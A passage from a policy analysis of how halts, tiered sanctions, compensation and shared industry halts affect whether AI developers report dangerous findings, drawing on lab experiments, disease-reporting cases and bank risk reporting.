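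Ayres and Braithwaite expected a more severe sanction at the top of their pyramid to produce more cooperation lower down, whereas in the reporting condition a severe restriction discourages reports. The effects differ because companies reach the top of the pyramid by refusing to cooperate, so the top sanction works like the concealment penalty. An AI developer can report promptly and cooperate fully but still face a halt if it fails to find a safeguard that works, so the prospect of a halt gives it a reason not to report.

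A regulator could separate these by using halts only to contain dangers and reserving other harsh measures, such as the loss of a licence, for developers that conceal findings or stall. It is less clear how well the threat of these measures works in practice. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues identified a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. They could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others.

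Companies may also use an escalation ladder to delay compliance. If delay costs them nothing, they can save money by negotiating, which postpones the expense of complying and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted delay to bring heavier penalties and more frequent inspections, after plenty of warning and enough time to comply. However, Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, observes that gradual escalation has proved challenging to implement.

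The most serious limit of tiered restrictions is that they can act too slowly. Suppose that 90% of developers report under tiered restrictions and 30% under an immediate halt, and that the first 90 days of tiered safeguards do nothing to contain the danger. If the harm would spread evenly over a year, a halt after 90 days still prevents three quarters of it in the reported cases, or about 68% of all the harm, compared with 30% for the immediate halt. If all the harm would come in the first month, the tiered restrictions prevent none of it. For example, if a model is stolen in that month, the regulator cannot recover the copy on day 90.

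*Regulatory Approaches, Models and Tools*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, advises regulators not to treat the pyramid as a rigid sequence, and to start higher up where non-compliance is serious or there is a risk of harm. That seems right for AI, but someone then has to decide where on the pyramid the response to each finding should start. The main evidence will usually be the developer's own report, so the developer again has a reason to understate the danger.

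Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Designing Smart Regulation*, argue that controlled escalation is possible only with measures that regulators can tighten by degrees, and that direct regulation and self-regulation suit it best. Their example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body of the American nuclear industry. It tried education, peer pressure and gradual nagging on companies that lagged behind, and turned to the government regulator after five years of frustration. A group of AI developers could handle the early stages of escalation in a similar way, though developers would release several generations of models in five years. A developer can gradually restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it has few ways to tighten access once it has published the model for anyone to download.

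### Time limits and conditions for resuming

A developer's expected loss from a halt depends on how long it thinks the halt will last. Suppose each month of a halt costs the developer $100 million, and it sees a 50% chance that the regulator will let it resume after two months, a 30% chance of ten months and a 20% chance of thirty. The average is ten months, so the expected cost is $1 billion, of which $600 million comes from the 20% chance of a thirty-month halt.

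A six-month limit reduces the average restriction to four months and the expected cost to $400 million. If concealment has a 0.2 probability of being discovered, the penalty needed to deter it falls from $4 billion to $1.6 billion. The real effect could be larger, because customers who would wait a month for a product may not wait a year, so later months may well cost more than early ones.

A time-limited halt could expire while the model is still dangerous. The law could let the regulator renew the halt by showing that the danger remains. This would protect developers from slow officials, but a developer that doesn't know how to fix the problem would still expect a long halt.

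If a rule states in advance what a model must achieve before a halt ends, the developer can estimate how long the halt will last. Suppose the developer feared that reporting would cost $1 billion when it did not know what officials would ask for. Clear conditions can make it more willing to report if it now expects a two-month halt, which would cost $200 million, but less willing if it expects a thirty-month halt, which would cost $3 billion. A stricter threshold for resuming, like the one Alaga and Schuett considered, would lengthen the halt and make reporting more expensive.

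A regulator can also ease a halt for developers that cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an idea from the economist Dilip Abreu's work on how companies in a cartel discipline each other. The punishment starts with a short, painful period, then moves to a longer, more pleasant one, which the offender reaches sooner by cooperating. A halted AI developer that handed over its test logs and let outsiders examine the model might resume limited use after a few weeks, while one that obstructed the investigation would remain under a full halt. The regulator would then get information that it might otherwise struggle to obtain.

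### Paying developers that report

A government could leave the halt as it is and pay the developer for part of the loss. Let T be a payment that goes only to developers that report. The reporting condition becomes c − T ≤ q(c + F), so the payment has to satisfy

T ≥ (1 − q)c − qF.

If a halt costs the developer $1 billion, the discovery probability is 0.2 and the penalty is $1 million, the compensation T has to be about $800 million. Raising the discovery probability to 0.5 lowers T to about $500 million. If the penalty also rises to $1 billion, the developer needs no compensation. Compensation this large therefore mostly makes up for detection and penalties that are too weak.

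The cost per extra report is higher still, because the government can't tell which developers would have reported anyway and so pays them too. If the payment raises the share of developers that report from 30% to 90%, the government pays 90 out of every 100 developers to get 60 more reports, which comes to $1.2 billion per extra report.

The government also doesn't know c. The developer knows more about the sales it has lost and has a reason to exaggerate them. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) argued more generally that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets, because firms dealing with a regulator are more likely to adopt a game-playing mentality.

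Under a tiered response, a payment can be too large as well as too small. In the example with a $1 billion halt at the top, the developer expected to lose $460 million by reporting its finding as second-tier. A payment of $540 million for reporting it honestly would reduce the net cost of the halt to the same amount, so the developer would no longer gain by understating the finding. But if the payment exceeded $800 million, the net cost of a halt would fall below the second tier's $200 million, and developers with second-tier findings would gain by exaggerating them.

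Compensating a developer for a danger it created also weakens its incentive to prevent the danger, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose $20 million of safety work would reduce the chance of a dangerous finding by five percentage points. A developer that would report the finding and bear the full $1 billion loss would save $50 million on average by doing this work. An $800 million payment cuts the loss to $200 million and the average saving to $10 million, so a developer that thinks only about money won't do the work. The payment weakens prevention mainly among developers that would have reported without it, because a developer that would have concealed the finding already had an expected loss of about $200 million.

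Governments face this problem when they destroy diseased farm animals and compensate the owners. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) models a farmer who decides how much to spend on preventing disease and, if the herd becomes infected, whether to report it. The government can't observe how much the farmer spent and may not discover a hidden infection. If the payment covers every loss, a farmer with an infected herd ends up better off than one who spent money on prevention and kept a healthy herd, so farmers have no financial reason to prevent disease.

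Gramig and colleagues propose combining the payment with a fine for failing to report. The government sets the fine high enough that even the farmer with the least incentive to report will do so, which leaves the payment only to encourage prevention. They found that the payment should fall as the infected share of the herd rises, over at least part of the range, because a heavily infected herd suggests that the farmer took few precautions. This inference fails for extremely contagious diseases, which can reach a herd however careful the farmer has been, so Gramig and colleagues would not reduce the payment in the same way for those diseases.

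At the time, the United States paid farmers the market value that culled animals would have had if healthy, but nothing for the interruption to their business. Gramig and colleagues thought that using one payment to encourage both prevention and reporting left the incentives for each unclear, and might encourage infection. Belgium and the Netherlands paid nothing for animals that had already died and only part of the value of sick ones, so a farmer who waited to report lost money.

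A similar division for AI would use a large concealment penalty to get reports and make any payment depend on the developer's care. With a penalty of $1 million, the payment has to encourage both reporting and prevention, and a payment large enough to get a report is too large to encourage much prevention. The regulator could at least pay less to developers that skipped standard tests, and reduce the payment for each week between the finding and the report. In 2016, the US Department of Agriculture similarly made bird flu payments conditional on farmers' earlier prevention efforts, according to Tonsor and Schulz (2018). Effort may be harder to judge in AI, since a new capability can surprise a careful developer, much as a very contagious disease can infect a careful farm.

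How regulators treat known dangers also affects whether companies look for unknown ones. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. Anything the investigation finds becomes public. After the product reaches the market, the regulator can fine the firm for a known harm and may be able to ban a product whose harm is unknown.

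Figueroa and colleagues found that fines and bans designed to make the regulator act efficiently leave the firm with no reason to investigate. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, finding the harm only brings a fine. If the regulator would ban such a product, evidence about the harm can avert the ban, but the maximum fine then takes all the profit. One remedy is to limit the fines when the expected harm is large, so that a firm that investigates keeps some of its profit. Their analysis concerns products that firms can't easily modify, such as asbestos. AI developers can often add safeguards after finding a problem, which gives them another reason to investigate.

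Compensation also needs a source of funding. Taxpayers fund the American livestock payments, and farmers pay no premium based on their own risk. Voters might object if a very rich company received $800 million because it had built something dangerous. Developers could pay into a common fund instead. With one compensated halt every two years, the fund would need $400 million a year, or $80 million from each of five developers. It could charge more to developers with poor safety records.

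*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a comparable arrangement for AI disasters, with a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Trout works for an AI insurance company. The proposal concerns damage from catastrophes, not a developer's losses during a halt. An insurer that did cover halts would face moral hazard, though it could refuse to cover developers that didn't let it inspect their safety work.

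### Halting rivals as well

Part of what a halted developer loses goes to its rivals. Suppose that $300 million of the $1 billion is revenue that nobody earns while the model is out of use, and $700 million is business that moves to other companies. If every rival must also halt for the same period, reporting costs the developer $300 million, and the penalty needed to deter concealment, at a discovery probability of 0.2, falls from $4 billion to $1.2 billion. If the halt does not apply to companies that would have taken half of that business, perhaps because they are in another country, reporting costs $650 million and the penalty needed is $2.6 billion.

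A shared halt also makes silence less attractive, since a rival with a similar model may report first and trigger the halt for every developer. If the chance of that is 50%, a developer that stays silent would still lose the $300 million half the time, and the penalty needed falls to $600 million.

This is expensive for the other companies. When one developer stops, the industry as a whole loses $300 million, because the other $700 million that the developer loses goes to its competitors. When five developers of the same size stop, the industry loses $1.5 billion, and customers lose all five models. Stopping all five may be worthwhile if the danger comes from a method they all use, but it is much harder to justify if the danger comes from one company's faulty safeguard.

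A levy on rivals' gains might achieve some of the same effect without stopping developers of safe models. In the example, the rivals that carry on gain $700 million, which would cover most of an $800 million payment to the developer that reported. Each rival's gain would be hard to calculate, and the rivals would dispute the figure.

When the firms in Figueroa and colleagues' model compete for a market that only one can win, each searches for dangers less than a monopolist would, because diverting resources to the search weakens its competitive position. The total amount of investigation can still be higher because several firms are looking, and this is more likely when luck largely determines who wins. If the winner is fairly predictable, competition reduces the total. The model doesn't include a shared halt, but one would probably make developers less afraid of their own tests, because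 a bad result would no longer make them lose the market to a competitor.

The leading company benefits least from this arrangement. If the halt exempts smaller developers or allows some research to continue, the leader's advantage shrinks while its best model is out of use. The leader is also the developer most likely to encounter a new danger first.

A lagging developer has more to gain from a halt than a leading one, whether or not the danger is real. Alaga and Schuett worried about this in their scheme but didn't estimate how strong the temptation to raise a false alarm might be. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared halt costs a lagging developer $50 million in sales but is worth $200 million to it because the leaders can't pull further ahead. A false alarm then earns it a net $150 million. If there is a 30% chance that someone will prove the alarm was deliberately false, the penalty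 has to be at least $500 million to deter it. The same motive is useful when the danger is real, because it gives a lagging developer good reason to search its own model for flaws that the leaders' models might share.

A $500 million penalty for false alarms would also discourage an honest developer with an ambiguous test result from reporting it. A better rule would probably stop the reporter's model at once and its rivals' models only after an outside tester had confirmed the danger in them. A lagging developer that raised a false alarm would then lose its own sales and gain nothing, provided the tester was reliable. An honest developer would fall behind its rivals only while the test lasted. If the $700 million of lost business builds up evenly over a ten-month halt, a one-month test adds $70 million to the cost of reporting.

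## Experiments and natural experiments on reporting

If the reporting condition is right, people should report less when they lose more by doing so. Economists have tested this on students in laboratories, and governments and farmers have repeatedly faced a similar choice during disease outbreaks, when they could expect a loss if they reported. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies and a regulator with an escalation ladder, but it tests whether secret benchmark questions make scores more informative and leaves disclosure rules for later work. Even a simulation of disclosure rules would only reflect what its designers assumed about how companies respond.

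### Students who could report their own accidents

For *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, Murphy and Stranlund (2005) recruited 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student chose the probability of an accident, from 5% to 95%, and earned more by taking more risk. An accident cost the student nothing, but there was a 60% chance of an audit, and an audit that found an accident brought a fine of $2.50. Hiding an accident therefore cost $1.50 on average.

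Students began with a version of the task with no reporting option. They then played six versions in which they could promise in advance to report any accident and pay a smaller fine for certain. In three of these, they had to pay 20 cents to learn whether an accident had happened, and couldn't report one without paying. Each version counted once for real money, and the students took home an average of about $20.

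The table gives totals for all 180 students. The last column, calculated from Murphy and Stranlund's estimates, counts accidents that nobody reported and no audit found.

| Fine for a reported accident | Cost of learning about it | Students who promised to report | Expected accidents | Accidents that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting option | Free | – | 92 | 37 |
| $2.35 | Free | 38 | 83 | 26 |
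| $1.50 | Free | 79 | 91 | 19 |
| $0.97 | Free | 117 | 112 | 13 |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 66 | 86 | 20 |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 94 | 99 | 15 |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 134 | 119 | 9 |

Reporting rose as its price fell, from 21% of students at $2.35 to 65% at $0.97. The reporting condition correctly predicts the direction of this change, but it also predicts that nobody reports above $1.50 and everybody reports below it, whereas the actual response was gradual. Some students may have disliked risk enough to pay extra for certainty, while others preferred to gamble, but Murphy and Stranlund did not measure attitudes to risk.

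Cheaper reporting also made students less careful. When the fine was $0.97, those who promised to report chose an accident probability of 69% on average, compared with 50% for the others. Lowering the fine from $1.50 to $0.97 led to about 20 more accidents in total but about 7 fewer hidden ones. With these numbers, the lower fine reduces total harm only if the authority can prevent about three quarters of the harm from each accident it learns about. That may be impossible for a chemical spill, where much of the damage is immediate. A dangerous AI capability found in a test has usually harmed nobody yet, so an effective response could prevent nearly all the harm. However, a milder restriction may also be less effective.

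The 20-cent charge is a small version of the testing problem. Although the students could easily afford it, the charge cut the number who promised to report from 79 to 66 when the fine was $1.50, and from 117 to 94 when the fine was $0.97. Serious evaluations of an AI model cost far more and take up the time of people who could be improving the product.

Outside the laboratory, leniency may mostly encourage companies to report minor violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Murphy and Stranlund cite a 2004 analysis by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that the policy had encouraged disclosure, but that the reported violations were minor compared with those the agency uncovered in its own audits. An AI regulator that judged its rules by the number of reports could therefore think they were working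 even if developers were not disclosing their serious findings.

Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, deliberately made reporting an accident more expensive than hiding it. Reporting cost 12 Australian dollars, while hiding an accident cost $7.50 on average, because participants faced a 50% chance of inspection and a $15 fine if caught. These amounts were the same for all 115 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Queensland, but the reporting rules differed. For 59 participants reporting was voluntary, and after an accident the computer asked whether they would like to report it. The other 56 had to file a report stating whether they had had an accident.

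Participants reported 10% of accidents when reporting was voluntary and 20% when it was compulsory. If the form of the question made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time in a simple comparison. In regressions that controlled for age, attitudes to risk and other differences, the gap was still about ten percentage points and was statistically clearer. Many people seem more willing to leave out a fact than to write down a false one.

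An AI regulator could apply this result by requiring every developer to state in writing, perhaps each quarter, whether it has a dangerous finding. If developers must report only when they have a finding, they can conceal it by staying silent. The written statement takes little effort and leaves the restriction as protective as before. But participants still hid 80% of their accidents when they had to lie to do so, so requiring a statement won't make up for a very severe restriction.

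Friesen and Gangadharan also measured the same people's honesty without fines or inspections. Participants solved number puzzles and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer from an envelope of coins, believing that nobody would check until they had left. Two thirds took exactly what they had earned. On average, participants took $2.43 too much, out of a possible excess of about $15. Such restraint is typical. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies, with more than 44,000 participants in total, in which people could gain money by lying about something such as a private die roll. Participants gave up about three quarters of the possible gain, and raising the payoff 500-fold didn't change that share much.

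Yet the people who took so little from the envelope concealed 85% of their accidents. The inspections and fines may have made concealment seem like a gamble that the rules allowed, or people may find it harder to accept a certain $12 loss than to forgo a few extra dollars. Either way, having honest employees is weak evidence that an AI company will report a finding that triggers a halt.

When people decide whether to report may also matter. The $2.35 fine in the Massachusetts experiment and the $12 fine in Queensland were both nearly 60% above the expected cost of silence. In Massachusetts, 21% of students promised to report before they knew whether they would have an accident. In Queensland, participants decided afterwards and could stay silent without lying, and they reported 10% of accidents. This is only weak evidence for asking developers to commit to disclosure before they test a model,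 because the experiments also differed in other ways.

I would not carry the percentages over to large firms, and the researchers don't claim that anyone should.

The experiments are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size, because companies decide under different conditions. A student in an experiment decides alone, knows the exact chance of an inspection and stands to lose a few dollars. In a company, the engineers who hold the evidence rarely decide whether to disclose it, lawyers review what goes out, and nobody knows how likely a finding is to leak.

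### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

Governments face larger stakes, and the best field evidence on how they respond comes from meningitis reporting. Epidemics of bacterial meningitis recur every 5 to 12 years in sub-Saharan Africa and kill about 3,000 to 10,000 people a year. Laxminarayan and colleagues studied two events that changed what a government could expect after reporting cases to the World Health Organization (WHO).

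Saudi Arabia began requiring Hajj pilgrims to be vaccinated against meningitis in 1988, after an outbreak during the previous year's pilgrimage to Mecca. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on people from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases might therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. After a large epidemic in 1996, the WHO set up a scheme that supplied subsidized vaccine to countries whose reported cases crossed an epidemic threshold, so governments had to report cases to get this help.

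The data cover 54 African countries from 1966 to 2002, but the regressions use only 1980 to 2002 and leave out the transition years 1988 and 1996. For each country and year, Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether the government reported any meningitis cases and whether that had changed since the year before. They compared the average change before the Hajj requirement, during it and after the vaccine scheme began. The regressions gave each country its own constant (a fixed effect), so lasting differences between countries could not produce the result. Measles reports served as a check, since neither the requirement nor the scheme should have affected them.

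The table shows the estimated yearly change in the share of countries reporting, in percentage points, compared with the trend before 1988. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Period | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajj requirement, 1989–1995 | −5.0 (−8.3 to −1.7) | −1.6 (−4.1 to +0.9) | −3.4 (−7.5 to +0.7) |
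| Vaccine scheme, 1997–2002 | +6.2 (+2.7 to +9.7) | −0.4 (−2.4 to +1.6) | +6.6 (+2.7 to +10.5) |

A fall of five percentage points a year adds up to about 19 fewer reporting countries over seven years, a large effect. However, the estimated fall shrinks after accounting for measles, and its interval then includes zero. In a simpler test without country constants, the fall could also be due to chance. The rise after 1996 remains in every version of the analysis. The evidence that a reward increases reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that a restriction reduces it.

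Most of the fall in reporting came from countries with little meningitis. Epidemics are common in the 21 countries of the "meningitis belt", which had reported about four and a half times as many cases per country as the others between 1966 and 1979. Reporting fell much less in the belt than outside it, and the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with a long record of epidemics could not credibly claim to have no cases, whereas a country with a few cases a year could stop reporting without arousing suspicion.

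A rival explanation is that vaccinated pilgrims brought less disease home. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that vaccination should then also have reduced reports from the worst-affected countries, but those reports barely fell. This reply isn't conclusive, because if countries outside the belt got their cases mainly from returning pilgrims, vaccination would have helped those countries most. However, Saudi Arabia did not enforce the requirement strictly and many pilgrims entered unvaccinated, which limits how much disease the requirement could have prevented.

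Real epidemics could also have affected how many countries reported meningitis. The number peaked in 1987, the year of the Hajj outbreak, and some decline would have followed anyway. Measles reports can't correct for this because they track a country's general reporting habits, not how much meningitis it had. Laxminarayan and colleagues got similar results when they measured changes over two years instead of one, which makes a brief epidemic a less likely cause.

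The vaccine scheme started alongside a standard WHO method for reporting meningitis, which improved reporting by itself. That method should have helped most inside the belt, but reporting increased more outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues also expected the Hajj requirement to have a stronger effect in Muslim countries. Their estimates are consistent with this, at −5.4 points a year in Muslim countries and −2.4 in the others. But only six countries counted as non-Muslim, and the margin of error for them is so wide that the comparison adds little. The researchers caution that a study of this kind cannot prove causation.

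The study is also weaker evidence about the effect of a restriction's severity than about the effect of having one at all. The restriction, a $55 vaccine and some extra attention at the border, was mild compared with a trade ban, and no group of countries faced a harsher version.

### Trade and travel barriers

Trade and travel bans more closely resemble a halt to AI development. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that governments have a reason to conceal outbreaks because other governments cannot credibly commit to avoid excessive measures once they learn of one. The evidence supports the claim about excessive measures. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO recommended against trade and travel restrictions because they would not stop the disease, but 47 states imposed them anyway. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) explains these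 restrictions as an attempt by leaders to avoid losing support at home. Close to a quarter of states also imposed restrictions against WHO advice during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

Worsnop adds that the WHO may make things worse when it declares an international emergency, because the declaration alarms voters without further deterring governments from imposing barriers. A tiered response for AI could have the same side effect. Even if a regulator attaches only modest safeguards to its second-highest tier, customers and foreign governments may stop using the model because of the label, whatever the regulator recommends.

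Countries that suffer from such bans impose them too. After the United States announced its first case of mad cow disease, 53 countries banned its cattle and beef, according to Choices (2005), an agricultural economics magazine. The World Organisation for Animal Health did not endorse closing borders over so few cases. The United States had blocked Canadian beef in May 2003, when Canada announced its first case. Every country that signed an international agreement to treat honest AI developers leniently would be similarly tempted to restrict a developer that disclosed a dangerous finding.

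It is harder to show that the fear of barriers delays reports. Data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 provide evidence that unwillingness to report, as well as inability to detect disease, caused delays. A legal duty to report doesn't remove the problem. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) named Iran, Nigeria, Sudan, Tunisia and Turkey among many countries that broke the international rule on prompt reporting.

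Many delays have more ordinary causes, however. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) draws on the experience of field epidemiologists, who described political and economic obstacles but also too few staff, too little diagnostic capacity and trouble getting funds. Milder consequences would not have sped up the reports that were delayed by these shortages. Frontier developers have more money than a district health office, but their safety teams can also be short of staff and computing power.

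South Africa's reporting of the Omicron coronavirus variant is the best-known case of a country suffering for its openness. Its scientists identified the variant in November 2021, and the government reported it quickly. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa, although the WHO advised against blanket bans. The South African government complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

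The case shows that reporting can lead to financial losses, but not that those losses deter people from reporting. South African scientists reported two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. One likely reason is that the people who found the variants worked in universities and public laboratories, gained recognition for publishing and did not run the airlines and hotels that lost business. An AI company employs both the people who find a danger and the people who would lose money from a halt. Outside evaluators with a right to publish would provide some of the separation that existed in South Africa.

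### Paying farmers for culled animals

Governments that cull diseased animals usually pay the owner, partly in the hope of getting earlier reports. International guidance treats this effect as established. A 2006 inter-agency report on bird flu, as summarized by the Communication Initiative, describes compensation as an incentive to report suspected outbreaks that can shorten the delay before containment. Measured effects are scarcer, and the clearest come from scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. Kuchler and Hamm's *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs* (2000) reports that farmers searched harder for infected animals in their flocks as payments rose. Accounts from the 1990s also describe farmers under pressure not to report mad cow disease after compensation for sick cattle fell.

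The number of reports can rise because farmers are more honest or because there is more disease. Muhammad and Jones (2008), in *The impact of federal indemnification on livestock biosecurity*, separate these two causes in a short model. A higher payment leads farmers to report a larger share of their infected animals. It may also lead them to spend less on prevention, so that more animals become infected, which also raises the number of reports. All American producers qualify for the payments, so there is no unpaid group to compare them with. If a government paid AI developers for reporting and reports then doubled, it would have the same difficulty telling whether developers had become more candid or more careless.

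The level of payment is also hard to set. According to a paper from the FAO, the United Nations food agency, getting farmers to report disease requires payments equal to or above the value of the animals, but payments this large can greatly weaken precautions against disease. The same trade-off appeared in the Massachusetts experiment, where students who expected an easy way out took more risk.

Tying compensation to prompt reporting may achieve more for the money. The US Department of Agriculture pays for birds it destroys because of bird flu but not for birds that have already died of it. The disease kills quickly, so a farmer who waits a few days to report it may lose much of the payment. Cutting compensation when an AI developer reports late would work the same way only if the test logs showed when the developer knew of the danger.

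USDA's *The HPAI Indemnity and Compensation Process* rules out bird flu payments for income lost to downtime, and payments for other livestock also exclude such losses. A halted developer keeps its model, computers and staff, so its losses come almost entirely from downtime. Studies of farmers are therefore a poor guide to how developers would respond to compensation, or how large it would have to be.

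### From governments to AI developers

A government that hides an outbreak risks its reputation and perhaps harsher sanctions later, but no authority can fine it the way a court could fine a company for concealment. AI developers under a strong law should therefore report more readily than governments do. The difference is small under a weak law. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a developer that expects a halt to cost it a billion dollars has nearly the same incentive to hide a finding as a government that expects a trade ban has to hide an outbreak.

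A government can usually delay news of an outbreak but not suppress it, because patients fill hospitals and travellers carry the infection abroad. An AI developer could conceal a dangerous finding for much longer, especially if only its own staff use the model.

Governments stopped reporting meningitis mainly where their silence was believable, which gives some idea of where AI developers might withhold findings. Silence is most believable from a developer with no record of dangerous models, or about a system that outsiders have never used. The largest developers with the most widely used models may be the least able to hide what they find. A regulator that concentrates on the famous products could miss the cases where developers can most easily withhold findings.

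Help for those who report seems the easiest feature of the disease cases to copy. Countries reported more once reporting brought them vaccine, which also helped control the outbreak. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that a government has little reason to search for an outbreak it could not control, particularly if finding one might bring sanctions. Similarly, a developer has little reason to test for a dangerous capability if it knows of no safeguard against it. Offering government security specialists or expert testers only to developers that report could both reward reporting and shorten a halt. This help would do less for a developer that mainly fears losing customers to a rival in the first few weeks of a halt.

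## Evidence from banks whose own risk figures trigger tougher requirements

A large bank resembles an AI developer much more closely than a student or a health ministry does. It measures its risk with models its own staff built, and the figure it reports to its supervisor determines how much capital it must hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. Holding more of it makes the public safer but costs the bank money, so the bank gains from reporting a low figure. AI developers likewise test their own models against the capability thresholds that determine which safeguards apply. For banks, however, researchers can compare the reported risk with the losses that followed.

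### Two graded schedules

Each day, banks that use their own models to set capital for their trading must state their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a bigger loss is called an exception, and an accurate model should produce two or three in a year of about 250 trading days. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks into green, yellow and red zones by their number of exceptions. A bank's capital requirement is its value at risk over ten days times a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions.

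The last two columns show the mistakes supervisors would make if they rejected every model with at least a given number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate models a cut-off here would reject | Models covering only 97% of days it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | – | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
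| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 77.9% |

The Committee rejected a single cut-off because none kept both kinds of mistake rare. In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic, and supervisors can stop the bank from using its model. A later schedule from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00, with almost the same proportional steps.

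The Committee chose the increases mainly to bring a weak model back up to the 99% standard, which makes them a poor deterrent. Suppose a bank understates its value at risk by 20% and its trading results follow a normal distribution. It can expect about eight exceptions in a year, which raises its multiplier to 3.75. Its capital requirement is then 3.75 times 80% of the true figure, or 3.00 times the true figure, the same as for an honest bank. Until the exceptions accumulate, the bank holds a fifth less capital than it should. A bank that understates by 30% can expect about 13 exceptions, which puts it in the red zone, but even there it must hold only 2.8 times the true figure.

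If the first bank then corrects its model, it must hold capital at 3.75 times the true figure until the old exceptions drop out of the twelve-month count. It would need less capital if it kept understating its risk. The deterrents are the extra scrutiny and the risk of losing permission to use its own model. Discovery is already likely, since a model that understates risk by about a fifth has only a 13% chance of staying in the green zone for a year, but the schedule lacks a large penalty for concealment.

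The second schedule, prompt corrective action, grades American banks by how much capital they have. Risk-weighted assets count safer assets at less than their full value. Banks also had to meet other ratios, but the main thresholds during the 2008 crisis were as follows.

| Tier | Main threshold |
|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Total capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% |
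| Undercapitalised | Below 8% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less |

Under the formal rules, restrictions on a bank tighten in tiers as its capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital and faces limits on its growth. If a bank falls into the bottom tier, regulators must normally put it into receivership within 90 days.

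*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. Only around 25% of the banks that failed were under prompt corrective action beforehand, although more than 80% had faced some public enforcement action. Correia and colleagues suggest that the formal requirements for triggering prompt corrective action may be too stringent. Overstated capital is probably part of the reason too, because it could make a bank appear to belong in a higher tier than it did until an examiner came. Corrections that banks made to their accounts after examinations explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years.

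### Understatement when capital is scarce

Raising capital is most expensive for a bank that is already short of it, so the same requirement is more severe for a weak bank than for a strong one. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used this difference to test whether severity affects honesty. The study took value-at-risk figures and exceptions from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, with 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value at risk but still have an exception on only one day in a hundred. Extra exceptions therefore mean the reported figure was too low, however risky the bank's trading was.

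Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%. The average capital charge for trading in 2008 was about $1.67 billion, so this understatement would have let a typical bank hold roughly $330 million less capital.

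The effect comes from the financial crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 through 2009, the estimate from their full method kept its sign but was indistinguishable from zero. Between 2002 and 2006, banks had far fewer exceptions than an accurate model would produce, so on average they seem to have overstated their risk. For AI, I take this as a reason to expect understatement mainly from developers that are running out of money or are in a very close race, because a restriction would hurt them most then.

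Timing also weakens the penalty. A bank that understates its risk in a crisis saves capital when capital is most expensive, and any higher charge comes later, perhaps after markets have recovered. Begley and colleagues point out that Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting leaves out this difference, and suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank understated its risk.

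The traffic light system also provides some evidence on how banks behave when they expect a penalty anyway. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if its figures are accurate. A bank with four or more will probably enter the yellow zone regardless, so it has less reason to be careful. Begley and colleagues found that banks with three or fewer past exceptions averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. Controlling for equity and other differences reduced the gap to a little over one exception.

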